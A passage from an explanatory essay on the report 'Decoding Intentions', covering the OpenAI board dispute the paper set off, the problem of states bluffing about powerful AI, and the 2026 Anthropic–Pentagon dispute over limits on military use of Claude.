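The report became famous because of a dispute at OpenAI, where Toner was a board member when she co-wrote it. *The New York Times* (2023), in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, described an email in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, told colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work and praise Anthropic's, at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies.

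The board fired Altman a few weeks later, in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors after the paper came out in an attempt to remove her. She said the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Altman said he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, according to *The New Yorker*, as relayed by The Decoder. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. So the paper set off one quarrel in a longer breakdown of trust, and it would be wrong to call it the cause of the firing. No comment by Imbrie on the affair has turned up.

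Altman had a point that fits the paper's own argument, since a board member's criticism can work as a signal to regulators even if she intends it only as scholarship.

### What if a rival is bluffing?

A government that plans to break its word has every reason to look sincere, and software makes this deception easier. An inspector can count missiles, but an update can change what an AI system does overnight without visibly changing the weapon that carries it.

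Patell and Guest consider the hardest version of the problem, in which the United States alone acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. The United States might promise not to use it that way, hoping to dissuade them from attacking first. But an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, then break its promise. In the terms used above, *G* could be enormous, while *K* might be small if voters don't mind their leaders breaking promises to adversaries. A sincere government might also change its mind, or lose an election to a party with other plans.

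*Decoding Intentions* says that signals are only part of a strategy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that government and industry can send a powerful signal by combining their messages and actions. It also recommends tabletop exercises with both allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the other reads a signal. It says signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences but calls them "still necessary". The instalment costs in the report, such as continuing verification and counts of chips, are also more promising than speeches because a rival could check them.

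This approach deals better with confusion than with deceit. A rival can learn through practice what a signal means, but not whether the sender is lying, and counting chips doesn't reveal what software runs on them. Patell and Guest do offer some support for a modest version of Imbrie's case. A rival that is unsure whether the United States can gain such an advantage, or would abuse it, may need only a little reassurance to hold back from war.

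### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the hope expressed in the report that companies and governments would send compatible messages. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

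Experts disagree about what the fight was over. Big Technology Podcast's *Pentagon Insider* (2026), an interview with former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, attributes it to personality conflicts and a breakdown of trust, with little real disagreement about current uses. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) describes it as a dispute about who decides how the military uses AI.

The courts have also split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

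By the standards of *Decoding Intentions*, Anthropic sent a strong signal, because it kept to its position despite serious and visible consequences. A foreign government trying to work out American intentions would have learned much less. It might conclude that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons without limits, or only that the Pentagon won't let a supplier write the rules, and the two call for very different responses. The appeals ruling also makes it harder for companies to offer this kind of reassurance. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, but a company needs some such ability to enforce limits on how a customer uses its models.
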